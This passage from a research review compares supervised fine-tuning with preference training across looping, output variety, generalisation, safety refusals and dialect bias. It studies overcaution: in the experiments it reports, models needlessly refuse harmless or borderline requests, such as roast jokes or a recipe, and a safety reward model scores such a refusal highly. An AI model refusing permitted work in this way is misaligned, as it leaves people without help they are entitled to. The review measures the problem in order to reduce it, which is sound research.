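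Demonstrations still affect how much a model repeats itself. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), earlier research linked this problem to repetition in the training text, and looping became less severe as instruction data improved and models got larger. Severe looping has since returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Their training examples include a lot of backtracking and rechecking, which can easily turn into a loop.

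Several methods add a negative signal to likelihood training. Unlikelihood training (2020) directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) adds a short stage after SFT for diffusion models, which don't have to write strictly from left to right. The preferred answer is an ordinary demonstration, and the rejected one is a copy with artificially repeated passages. The paper avoids using the model's own answers as rejected examples because some of them may be good. The *Jais 3* developers instead collected loops that their models had produced and trained all six models in the family against them, in a short stage between SFT and reinforcement learning.

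The last two methods use preference training, but nobody compares answers because the developers decide in advance that loops are bad. If these methods work, that shows rejected examples are useful, but it provides no evidence about learning from human judgments.

### Translations that loop

The most detailed figures come from machine translation. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), Tang, Chatterjee and Garg started from ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama 2. Its developers had already trained it on example translations and then on preferences about general translation quality. It rarely failed badly, so the researchers had it translate millions of English news sentences into five languages and used an automatic scorer to find translations whose meaning was far from the source.

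Between 58% and 86% of these failures, labelled hallucinations in the paper, were loops, depending on the language. A translation counted as a loop if its most frequent 4-gram appeared at least two more times than the most frequent 4-gram in the source. For example, one English sentence said that voting in five Indian states would begin on 7 November. The German translation started with "Am 7., 8., 9., 10." and went on counting to 31.

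For each failure, Tang and colleagues sampled 40 new translations from the same model, and another automatic scorer picked the one closest in meaning to the source. That translation became the preferred answer and the failed one the rejected answer. This gave about 16,600 pairs without human labelling. The rejected translations averaged 844 characters, compared with 168 for the preferred ones, so the difference within a pair was often obvious.

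Leaving out a small adjustment for the difference in quality, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred translation.

Training on these pairs, mixed with ALMA's original preference data, reduced the hallucination rate on new sentences from 0.127% to 0.005%. Tang and colleagues had chosen the training examples with the same scorer that measured this rate, so they also tested the models with the 4-gram detector alone. By that measure, looping fell from 0.808% to 0.064%. General translation quality was almost unchanged. The hallucination rate also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% in French, Italian and Spanish, which had no pairs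 in the new training data, so the improvement extended beyond the five languages that did.

ALMA-7B-R had already been through both supervised and preference training, so these results don't compare a supervised model with a preference-trained one. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues trained two models on the same data, one with only the SFT term and the other with only the preference term, and tuned the settings for each. The table gives the number of hallucinations in about 473,000 translations per language.

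| Language | Before | SFT term only | Preference term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 216 | 10 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 124 | 5 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 441 | 72 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 127 | 83,836 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 931 | 174 | 73 |

The paper reports average hallucination rates of 0.078% for the SFT term alone and 3.556% for the preference term alone, but almost all of the second figure comes from Russian. In the other four languages combined, the preference term cut hallucinations by 91% and the SFT term by 39%. In Czech, German and Icelandic, SFT on good translations made hallucinations more common. Good translations give the model no direct evidence against loops, while preference training does so by including loops as rejected outputs.

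The Russian result shows the danger of using the preference term alone. That term depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected translations, so training can reduce the loss by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than either translation. *Antislop* lists falling probabilities for preferred answers as a known problem with DPO. This problem probably explains the Russian failures, and why adding the SFT term, which keeps the preferred translation probable, removed them.

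Preference training may make a model loop less without removing whatever causes the loops. Wang and colleagues studied this in 23 models from four families. They found a small set of internal units whose activity distinguished looping from normal text, then estimated the low-dimensional subspace in which that activity mostly varied. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $r$-dimensional subspaces before and after training, the overlap is

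$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_a^{\top}U_b\rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. SFT changed the subspace considerably. Reward-based training mostly left it in place and changed how often the model entered the states associated with looping, or how strongly those states affected its output. The same was true of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

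If this is right, a model trained by reinforcement learning to stop looping could start looping again on prompts that return it to the old states. But any training that changes the weights less will also tend to leave such a subspace in place, so the contrast may partly reflect how much each method changed the weights rather than a difference in kind.

### How PPO affected variety

Kirk and colleagues ran the main comparison of variety across training stages, using LLaMA 7B, an open model from 2023. They trained an SFT model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its 2020 summarisation study. They then trained the SFT model further using PPO with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. As a control, they used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the SFT model. To measure variety, they sampled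 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

PPO sharply reduced the variety of wording and content among summaries of the same post. It reduced this variety much less across summaries of different posts. Logical variety hardly changed in either comparison.

The paper shows the LLaMA results only in charts, but it gives figures for OPT, an older family of models trained in a similar way. These are the scores for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

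| Measure | SFT, per prompt | PPO, per prompt | SFT, across prompts | PPO, across prompts | Best-of-N, across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Content | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A model that wrote exactly the same summary 16 times would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for variety of wording. The PPO model's 0.07 therefore means it wrote almost the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's did.

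These figures qualify two of the LLaMA findings. Logical variety per prompt fell steeply in OPT, as expected when the summaries are nearly identical, so its stability in LLaMA may not be general. The small loss of variety across prompts seen in LLaMA was also absent in the largest OPT model, although the smallest showed a clear loss. The evidence that RLHF reduces variety across prompts is much weaker than the evidence that it reduces variety per prompt, although Kirk and colleagues describe their LLaMA result as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike.

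The effect also did not clearly extend beyond summaries. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety in initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures don't work well on longer answers, especially because RLHF models tend to write more.

### What best-of-16 isolates

Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as PPO but does not change the language model's weights. If its outputs lost as much variety as PPO's, the reward model's scoring would be enough to explain the loss.

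In LLaMA, best-of-16 answers varied across prompts about as much as SFT answers or more, in both wording and content. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain PPO's small loss of variety across prompts. PPO's loss of variety among answers to the same prompt was large, but their main comparison of that variety includes only SFT and PPO. Adding best-of-16 would have required 256 samples per post, because each of the 16 answers compared would be chosen from 16 samples.

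Best-of-16 also optimizes the reward less strongly than PPO can. It can make an answer at most 16 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, while PPO has no such fixed limit. A difference between their results could therefore come from the strength of optimization rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence from the SFT model would separate these explanations.

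Changing the KL penalty varies the strength of training more directly. Kirk and colleagues tried $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that variety per prompt fell as the penalty rose, while the summaries generally got worse. They had expected a larger penalty to preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The exact optimum of the penalised objective moves towards the reference model as $\beta$ grows, so the trained models were evidently some way from that optimum, though the paper does not explain why. Developers therefore can't count on a larger KL penalty to restore variety.

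### Variety among good answers

A set of answers can be varied because many of them are bad. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted variety only among answers that meet a standard of quality. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described an input and left the model free to decide what to compute from it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their results matched. The basic measure is

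$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct valid programs}}{\text{number of programs sampled}}$$

Suppose an SFT model writes ten programs, of which four are valid and all four are different. It scores 0.4. A preference-trained model writes eight valid programs, two of them duplicates of others, and scores 0.6. Its valid programs are more repetitive, but a user still gets six usable ideas instead of four. (These figures are also invented.)

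The real models showed the same pattern. Preference-trained Llama models had effective diversity 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT versions because they wrote many more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates. Kirk and colleagues' finding therefore holds here only among valid outputs, and whether it matters depends on how many samples are usable to begin with. The SFT summaries in Kirk's study were mostly usable, so PPO could add less effective diversity by producing more usable outputs than it could on a task where most attempts fail.

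The programming result needs two qualifications. First, for most comparisons, Shypula and colleagues use a pairwise version of the measure that counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. If the share of valid programs rose from 20% to 50%, the score would rise from about 0.32 to 0.50 even if every valid program did the same thing. Second, the gain came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning. DPO's advantage over SFT was 0.39 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. In Tülu 3, the model family used for the reinforcement learning comparison, reinforcement learning used automatically checked rewards, so the gain is weak evidence about human preferences in particular.

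DPO did have a clear advantage in creative writing, at 0.96 standard deviations after adjustment for story quality. A language model judged both the quality of the stories and their similarity. Without the adjustment, stories from preference-trained models were much more alike than those from SFT models, so the advantage depends heavily on how far one trusts the judge's ratings of quality.

### When SFT removes the variety

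Kirk's SFT model kept its variety partly because thousands of Reddit users had written its demonstrations in their own styles. SFT also reproduces a lack of variety in the demonstrations. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied a case where the demonstrations came from fewer sources. They tested the OLMo 3 7B checkpoints from every training stage on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The table shows the variety of content after each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

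| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and nearly all of its loss of variety happened at SFT. The Instruct version used a wider range of sources, so DPO had more variety left to remove. Both versions ended up with almost the same amount of variety. A researcher who studied only Instruct would therefore attribute much more of the loss to DPO than one who studied only Think. The comparison is imperfect because the developers started Instruct's SFT stage from the Think SFT model, so its 38% loss includes some recovery from the earlier 62%.

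RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards directly to the pretrained model. It kept nearly all of the variety even without a KL penalty, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers uniform. But on a set of school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models were right only 49% to 61% of the time on a single try, compared with 93% for Think, so some of their extra variety was wrong answers.

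Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the decline in variety came from fewer wrong answers and how much from less variety among correct ones. After they removed the incorrect answers, about 83% of the decline remained on a test of following precise formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. Most of the apparent loss in programming therefore came from improved accuracy.

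The results also depended on how variety was measured. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied content fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone using only an n-gram count, which measures wording, would have concluded that training made the model more creative.

### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

Kirk and colleagues tested whether preference training helps a model with prompts unlike its training data, which might make the loss of variety worthwhile. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries. On both Reddit posts and the less familiar news articles, best-of-16 had the highest win rate, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news by roughly similar amounts, so PPO's advantage over SFT was no greater on unfamiliar material.

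The reward model agreed with human choices almost as often on news (71.6%) as on Reddit (75.8%). This helps explain why best-of-16, which uses the reward model to choose among the SFT model's summaries, transferred to news as well as the SFT model did.

Two people compared 25 summaries from each model with the reference summaries. On news, they preferred the model's summary to the reference 30% of the time for both PPO and SFT, whereas GPT-4 did so 24% of the time for PPO and only 8% for SFT. With 25 articles, this disagreement could easily be chance, but it is some reason for caution about PPO's lead on news, which rests on GPT-4's judgment.

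To test how models follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues used models that the AlpacaFarm project had trained from LLaMA 7B. They tested three sets of prompts: new ones generated in the same way as the training data, the moderately different AlpacaEval set, and a harder set with several linked steps in each prompt. In one of the hard prompts, the model has to summarize the Cold War's history, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today. PPO beat best-of-16 and SFT on all three sets. Every model's performance dropped by about the same amount on AlpacaEval, but on the multi-step prompts PPO's dropped much less than SFT's.

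In direct comparisons, the win rates of PPO and best-of-16 against SFT were also slightly higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar prompts, each by about 3.5 percentage points. Since both gained equally, the cause was probably the reward model they shared. PPO had a large relative advantage only on the multi-step prompts.

Length could explain some of that advantage. A prompt with three parts needs a longer answer, and an SFT model that tends to write briefly may skip a part. PPO models write more, so they could win more often on such prompts without understanding unfamiliar instructions any better. Kirk and colleagues mention that the difference in length is a problem for measuring variety, but they did not adjust the win rates for it.

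### Can better demonstrations do the same?

Several later studies concluded that SFT memorises its training data while reinforcement learning generalises. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of the difference comes from poorly chosen demonstrations. One of their two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on small grids with one box, then tested them with renamed moves, larger grids and more boxes.

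A model trained by SFT on correct moves alone solved 98% of familiar puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves, for example by using 1 for "up". To find out why, Lin and colleagues showed the model the new names but scored its answers by the old ones, and it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that named the moves, because that part never changed during training.

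They then tried two changes to the demonstrations. One gave the moves different random names in each example, so that the model had to read the instructions. The other added worked reasoning before each answer. These are the success rates for a Qwen model:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves named 1 to 4 | Moves named at random | Two boxes | Large grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
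| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 84% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 98% | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 55% | 36% | 10% |

Varying the prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles. Adding worked reasoning helped with those. With both changes, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on every Sokoban test. In the other task, an arithmetic card game, SFT did better on every test except five-card hands with a Llama model, where reinforcement learning scored 37% and SFT scored 23%.

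SFT can clearly generalise well beyond its demonstrations, but the comparison favours it in several ways. Lin and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run with varied prompts. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places, with the Llama version solving only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles. The worked reasoning came from another Qwen model that they had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. Part of what the SFT models learned therefore came from reinforcement learning.

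These experiments used task rewards with definite right answers, so they don't directly test whether the result holds for human preferences. The AlpacaFarm models had already trained on a wide variety of instructions, so a fixed prompt probably didn't cause the SFT version's trouble with multi-step requests. The cause may have been a lack of multi-step demonstrations. Adding some to the SFT data and comparing the resulting model with PPO at equal answer length would test this.

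## Experiments on harmful content and refusal

A model can avoid doing harm by refusing every request, so studies of harmful content have to measure how much helpfulness is lost in safety training as well as how much harm is prevented. They also have to specify the kind of harm, because a model can write abusive language, give polite and fluent help with a crime, or judge people by their dialect, and training against one of these may not affect the others.

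### Measuring harm and needless refusal

Tests of toxic wording, such as the one in the InstructGPT study, score how a model continues a sentence. The prompts aren't requests for help, so a low toxicity score doesn't show that the model would refuse a dangerous request.

Tests of harmful help use requests that a model should not fulfil. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models of that name, three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a safety violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. A safe but unhelpful answer scored 3. Tests of needless refusal use harmless prompts, often ones that look harmful. Meta's test included a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

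These tests give two basic rates:

$$H = \frac{\text{harmful prompts refused}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}, \qquad B = \frac{\text{harmless prompts refused}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

Suppose there are 100 prompts of each kind. A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so its harmlessness score is perfect, but $B$ is 100% and nobody can use it. A second model refuses 92 of the harmful prompts and 15 of the harmless ones, and gives harmful help in five of the eight cases where it should have refused but didn't. On harmlessness alone, this far more useful model looks worse. (These figures are invented.)

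An answer that doesn't refuse a harmful prompt isn't always harmful. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) report a human check of Arabic answers in which 44 answers to harmful prompts did not effectively refuse, but only 25 of them were harmful. The others were confused, mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, or steered the user towards something safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also gives examples of incoherent answers for which automatic safety judgments were unreliable.

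The two rates can also help to show whether training has made a model better at recognising harmful requests or just more cautious. A standard measure from signal detection theory is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(B)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that refuses at random has $H = B$ and a $d'$ of zero. The second model above has a $d'$ of 2.4. If training only made it more cautious, it might refuse 97% of harmful prompts and 29% of harmless ones, and its $d'$ would still be 2.4. Better recognition would raise $d'$. The measure is approximate because it assumes that the model's internal signal of harm follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of prompt.

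### Early safety training at Anthropic and Meta

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness at Anthropic. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two answers at each turn. Reinforcement learning started from a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it had just read examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations, rather than from a model that had gone through ordinary SFT.

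Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. This makes sense because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. Reward models trained on both could judge both, and the language models trained against them were much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone. Both groups of language models had the same starting point and algorithm, so the difference came from the preferences and not from reinforcement learning itself.

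The preferences also had side effects. Some early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by answering harmful requests with "I can't answer that", and that it only has to recognise such requests to learn this. Because crowdworkers had picked the worse answer each time, the data also contained little information about what makes a response really good. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

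Meta first trained the model on demonstrations, for which annotators wrote prompts that might provoke unsafe answers and then wrote safe, helpful replies. The model soon produced safe answers that were often more detailed than the average annotator's, including explanations of why a topic was sensitive, so after a few thousand demonstrations Meta switched to RLHF with a separate safety reward model. SFT had taught the model how to write a safe answer, but the model did not always give one when it should have. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early supervised version wrote one, while a later RLHF version refused and explained why.

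Meta's report doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage. The largest model's share of toxic outputs on a standard test fell from 24.6% to 0.01%, but this compares the pretrained model with the final one. Meta also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside 900,000 helpfulness examples. As safety data increased, average safety scores rose and helpfulness scores stayed level. But the scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the report says that training followed the supervised recipe, even though it describes this as an experiment on the RLHF stage.

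One example shows how a safety score can reward needless refusal. A user asked for jokes for a comedy roast. The model trained with 10% of the safety data supplied some, and the safety reward model scored its answer 0.18. The model trained with 50% refused and scored 0.94. Even with all the safety data, the model needlessly refused only about 0.05% of Meta's ordinary prompts, but it did so much more often on a set of 210 borderline prompts.

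### Preference methods against a supervised baseline

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, September 2025) has the broadest comparison of methods. The experiments started from LLaMA 7B after SFT on general instructions, then applied several preference methods to a mixture of general and safety comparisons. One of these methods, KTO, wasn't in the earlier experiments and learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received harmful help at a low sampling temperature. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its safety verdicts matched people's 98.4% of the time.

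| Method | Prompts like the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The SFT model behind the drop from 91.4% to 0.4% had seen no safety data, while the preference methods had about 10,800 safety comparisons. The table therefore shows that training on safety preferences works, but not whether it works better than training on safety demonstrations. ORPO is the closest available substitute for a model fine-tuned on safe answers, since its loss includes ordinary SFT on the preferred answers. Its poor results on unfamiliar prompts suggest that imitating safe answers would not have matched DPO, but ORPO also has a preference term and different training settings.

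Best-of-16 sampling suggests that the SFT model very rarely gave safe answers to the hardest prompts. At a higher temperature, 8.7% of its answers to DataAdvisor prompts were safe, meaning that they gave no harmful help. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, 16 samples would include at least one 77% of the time, but best-of-16 produced a safe answer only 26% of the time. The reward model may have scored some harmful answers above safe ones, but PPO training with the same reward model led to safe answers on 98% of the prompts. It is more likely that the SFT model's few safe answers were concentrated on certain prompts, and that PPO made safe answers common on prompts where they had been very rare.

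At the low temperature, every method refused about 2% or fewer of the harmless prompts. But these prompts were ordinary instructions, and Meta's results suggest that borderline ones would be a harder test. Janiak and colleagues had also limited how far PPO could move from the SFT model, because needless refusals rose steeply beyond that limit.

SFT lost the most factual accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, while DPO and KTO did best. The preference methods other than ORPO reduced the variety of content, as in the experiments on summaries, although an average of three diversity measures hardly changed. Models trained with DPO were the most likely to suggest a safe alternative when refusing unfamiliar harmful requests, but they were too wordy elsewhere.

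### When the demonstrations include refusals

Zbib and colleagues included safety data in the supervised fine-tuning of five models that can write Arabic, and tested them on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts written by people. When SFT used only refusals, all five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within about 30 training steps. Adding helpful demonstrations to the training data largely solved this. The researchers then applied DPO, with refusals preferred to harmful answers on harmful prompts and helpful answers preferred to refusals on harmless ones.

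The table gives $H$ and $B$ for the four models with a direct DPO measurement. The values of $d'$ follow from those rates.

| Model | Before, $H$ / $B$ | After SFT, $H$ / $B$ | After DPO, $H$ / $B$ | $d'$ at the three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 89.5 / 13.7 | 1.91, 2.33, 2.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 86.1 / 17.9 | 1.87, 2.21, 2.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 96.2 / 31.3 | 2.08, 2.23, 2.26 |
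| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 88.1 / 16.3 | 1.95, 2.40, 2.16 |

SFT made all four models better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. DPO made Qwen 7B less cautious and Llama more cautious, but hardly changed how well either could tell the prompts apart. It made the other two models slightly worse at telling them apart. These results are the most direct evidence that a preference stage can change how readily a model refuses without improving its recognition of harm.

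Some caution is warranted because the starting models had already been through their developers' own post-training, so the experiments did not test a clean sequence of one supervised stage and one preference stage. Zbib and colleagues also chose the best of several SFT mixtures using the same test prompts, which favours SFT. Their refusal classifier agreed with people 88.7% of the time, so small differences in $d'$ mean little. DPO's pairs may also have added little to what the models had already learned from the demonstrations.

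A similar experiment in Hausa, a West African language, seems to separate the roles of SFT and DPO more clearly. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. Every version of their Qwen model refused all 500 harmful prompts. After SFT on 3,000 carefully edited examples, the model also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, and DPO cut this to 11.0%.

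But the model had refused only 9.6% of harmless prompts before any of this training. DPO also returned its helpfulness and refusal quality almost exactly to their original levels, and 96% of the original model's refusals were in poor Hausa. DPO may therefore have largely undone the SFT instead of teaching the model when to refuse. The figures also don't fit the paper's scale, which classes each answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused. A model that refused 11% of these prompts would score at least 0.445 for helpfulness on that scale, but the reported score is 0.255.

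*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes open models whose training data targeted safety among other skills. In the 405-billion-parameter version, safety was already high after SFT, and preference training did not improve it. The average over six safety tests was 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after a final stage with automatically checked rewards. Over the same stages, the average on the other tests rose from 76.3 to 79.0 and then 80.0.

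### How DPO lowered toxicity inside a small model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model from 2019, to find out whether DPO removes a harmful ability or only stops a model from using it.

They first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to toxicity. They then looked for parts of the network that push the state in that direction. Much of the network consists of blocks that compute

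$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the current internal state. Each key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines when a unit becomes active, $\sigma$ is a function that is close to zero for inactive units, and the unit adds the value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the state. Some value vectors made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final state lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that it contributed to toxic output.

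Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was the model's ordinary output, and the rejected one was its output when they steered it towards toxicity. DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

After DPO, the toxic value vectors and the keys that activate them were almost unchanged. DPO had taught the model to bypass these toxic units through many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shifted the internal state so that it activated the keys less often. Making the units easier to activate again returned the toxicity score to 0.458.

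Later work found this account incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested several models by setting the toxic units' activity to its level after DPO and leaving everything else as it was before DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must involve other units. This result is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that the toxic units can survive training.

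The study also doesn't compare DPO with SFT. Training GPT-2 only on the preferred continuations might have produced the same kind of bypass, or no change at all. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the changes small and spread out, but they didn't test this. Their model wasn't an assistant and wasn't trained to refuse requests, so the results concern abusive wording and may not apply to whether a model helps with harmful requests.

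### Biases that the preferences did not target

Biased judgment needs a different kind of test because a model can hold a bias without writing anything offensive. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, used matched-guise probing, a method adapted from experiments in which people judge the same message in two accents. They gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English ($a_i$) and the other in Standard American English ($s_i$). They then measured how likely the model was to describe the writer with a trait $t$, such as "brilliant":

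$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid a_i)}{p(t\mid s_i)}$$

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. Because the prompt never mentions race, the score measures covert bias. Replacing the tweets with explicit racial labels measures overt bias.

Llama 3 8B associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. DPO, ORPO and the reinforcement learning method RLOO largely preserved this pattern, although overt bias changed more. The same was true of DPO on a Mistral model. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the gender biases of their RLHF models closely followed those of the underlying language models.

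Barnhart and colleagues also ran DPO on Llama 3 with and without prior SFT on 100,000 general examples. Without SFT, the average trait score on matched tweets rose by 0.175, so the ratio inside the logarithm grew by about 19%. With SFT, the score rose by 0.053, and the ratio grew by about 5%. Overt trait scores fell by 0.365 without SFT and by 0.032 with it. The researchers conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases.

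That conclusion may be too strong. The average scores for occupations on matched tweets changed more with SFT than without it (0.077 against −0.022), although they varied less from one occupation to another. A model that already writes like an assistant may also have less to learn from DPO, so its biases could change less because the whole model changes less. The paper doesn't compare how much DPO changed the two models overall. The preference data was about helpfulness and harmlessness, not dialect, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. The results show that general safety preferences did not fix covert bias, but not whether preferences aimed at it would.

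### Refusals from statements of belief

SFT can also make a model refuse requests even when no demonstration contains a refusal. In an informal experiment, a researcher fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model on 6,000 questions and answers. Half covered ordinary subjects such as geography, and half were answered from the perspective of someone with Catholic beliefs, including moral ones. None of the answers was a refusal. The fine-tuned model refused about 17% of roughly 40 requests that conflict with Catholic teaching, and deflected or partly answered another 17%.

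The effect was much stronger when 10% of the examples were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, such as an unclear question or a lack of current information. The model then refused 80% of the conflicting requests but only 8% of 40 unrelated ones. It had apparently learned from the refusals that it could refuse, and from the other examples what to object to.

The model might have learned to link Catholicism with refusal from pretraining text, which contains many examples of Catholics objecting to things. The researcher therefore invented a religion that worships a divine blade of grass and forbids single-grain bread. After training on the religion's doctrines and the same kind of non-moral refusals, a model refused about 60% of requests that broke the religion's rules. In some of the failures, the model misunderstood the religion and, for example, recommended single-grain bread as especially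 holy. The tests were small and relied on an automatic judge, but inventing a religion is a good way to rule out memorised refusals.

These results make it hard to argue that only preference training produces refusals that were never demonstrated. Preference training can teach a model to avoid harmful answers when earlier training hasn't, as PPO and DPO did for a supervised model trained without safety data. But where demonstrations had already taught refusal, the preference stage mostly changed how readily the model refused, and on Arabic prompts it did not clearly improve the model's judgment of what was harmful. The best evidence that preferences can do more is how well DPO and PPO generalised in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues. Training another SFT model on the preferred answers from the same safety data would show how much of that generalisation came from the preferences and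 how much from the safe answers themselves.

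## Observations of released models before and after preference training

Some developers publish a copy of a model after each stage of its training, so anyone can compare the supervised version with the preference-trained one on the same questions. These models are trained at full scale on a wide mix of tasks, so they are closer to the assistants people use than the single-task models in many controlled experiments. But developers change the prompts, the source of the answers and the training method all at once between stages, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) rightly calls such comparisons observational. The order of the stages also matters. In OLMo 2 7B, failures on a recall test fell from 194 to 58 per 400 after SFT and then only to 49 after DPO, but SFT came first, so few failures remained for DPO to fix.

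Most of the evidence comes from two open model families, Tülu 3 from 2024 and OLMo 3 from late 2025. Ai2 trained both with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which most of the rewards come from automatic checks. The newest of the ten staged models listed in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) is OLMo 3.1 32B, and Ai2 announced no newer OLMo language model between August and November 2026.

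### Length, layout and win rates

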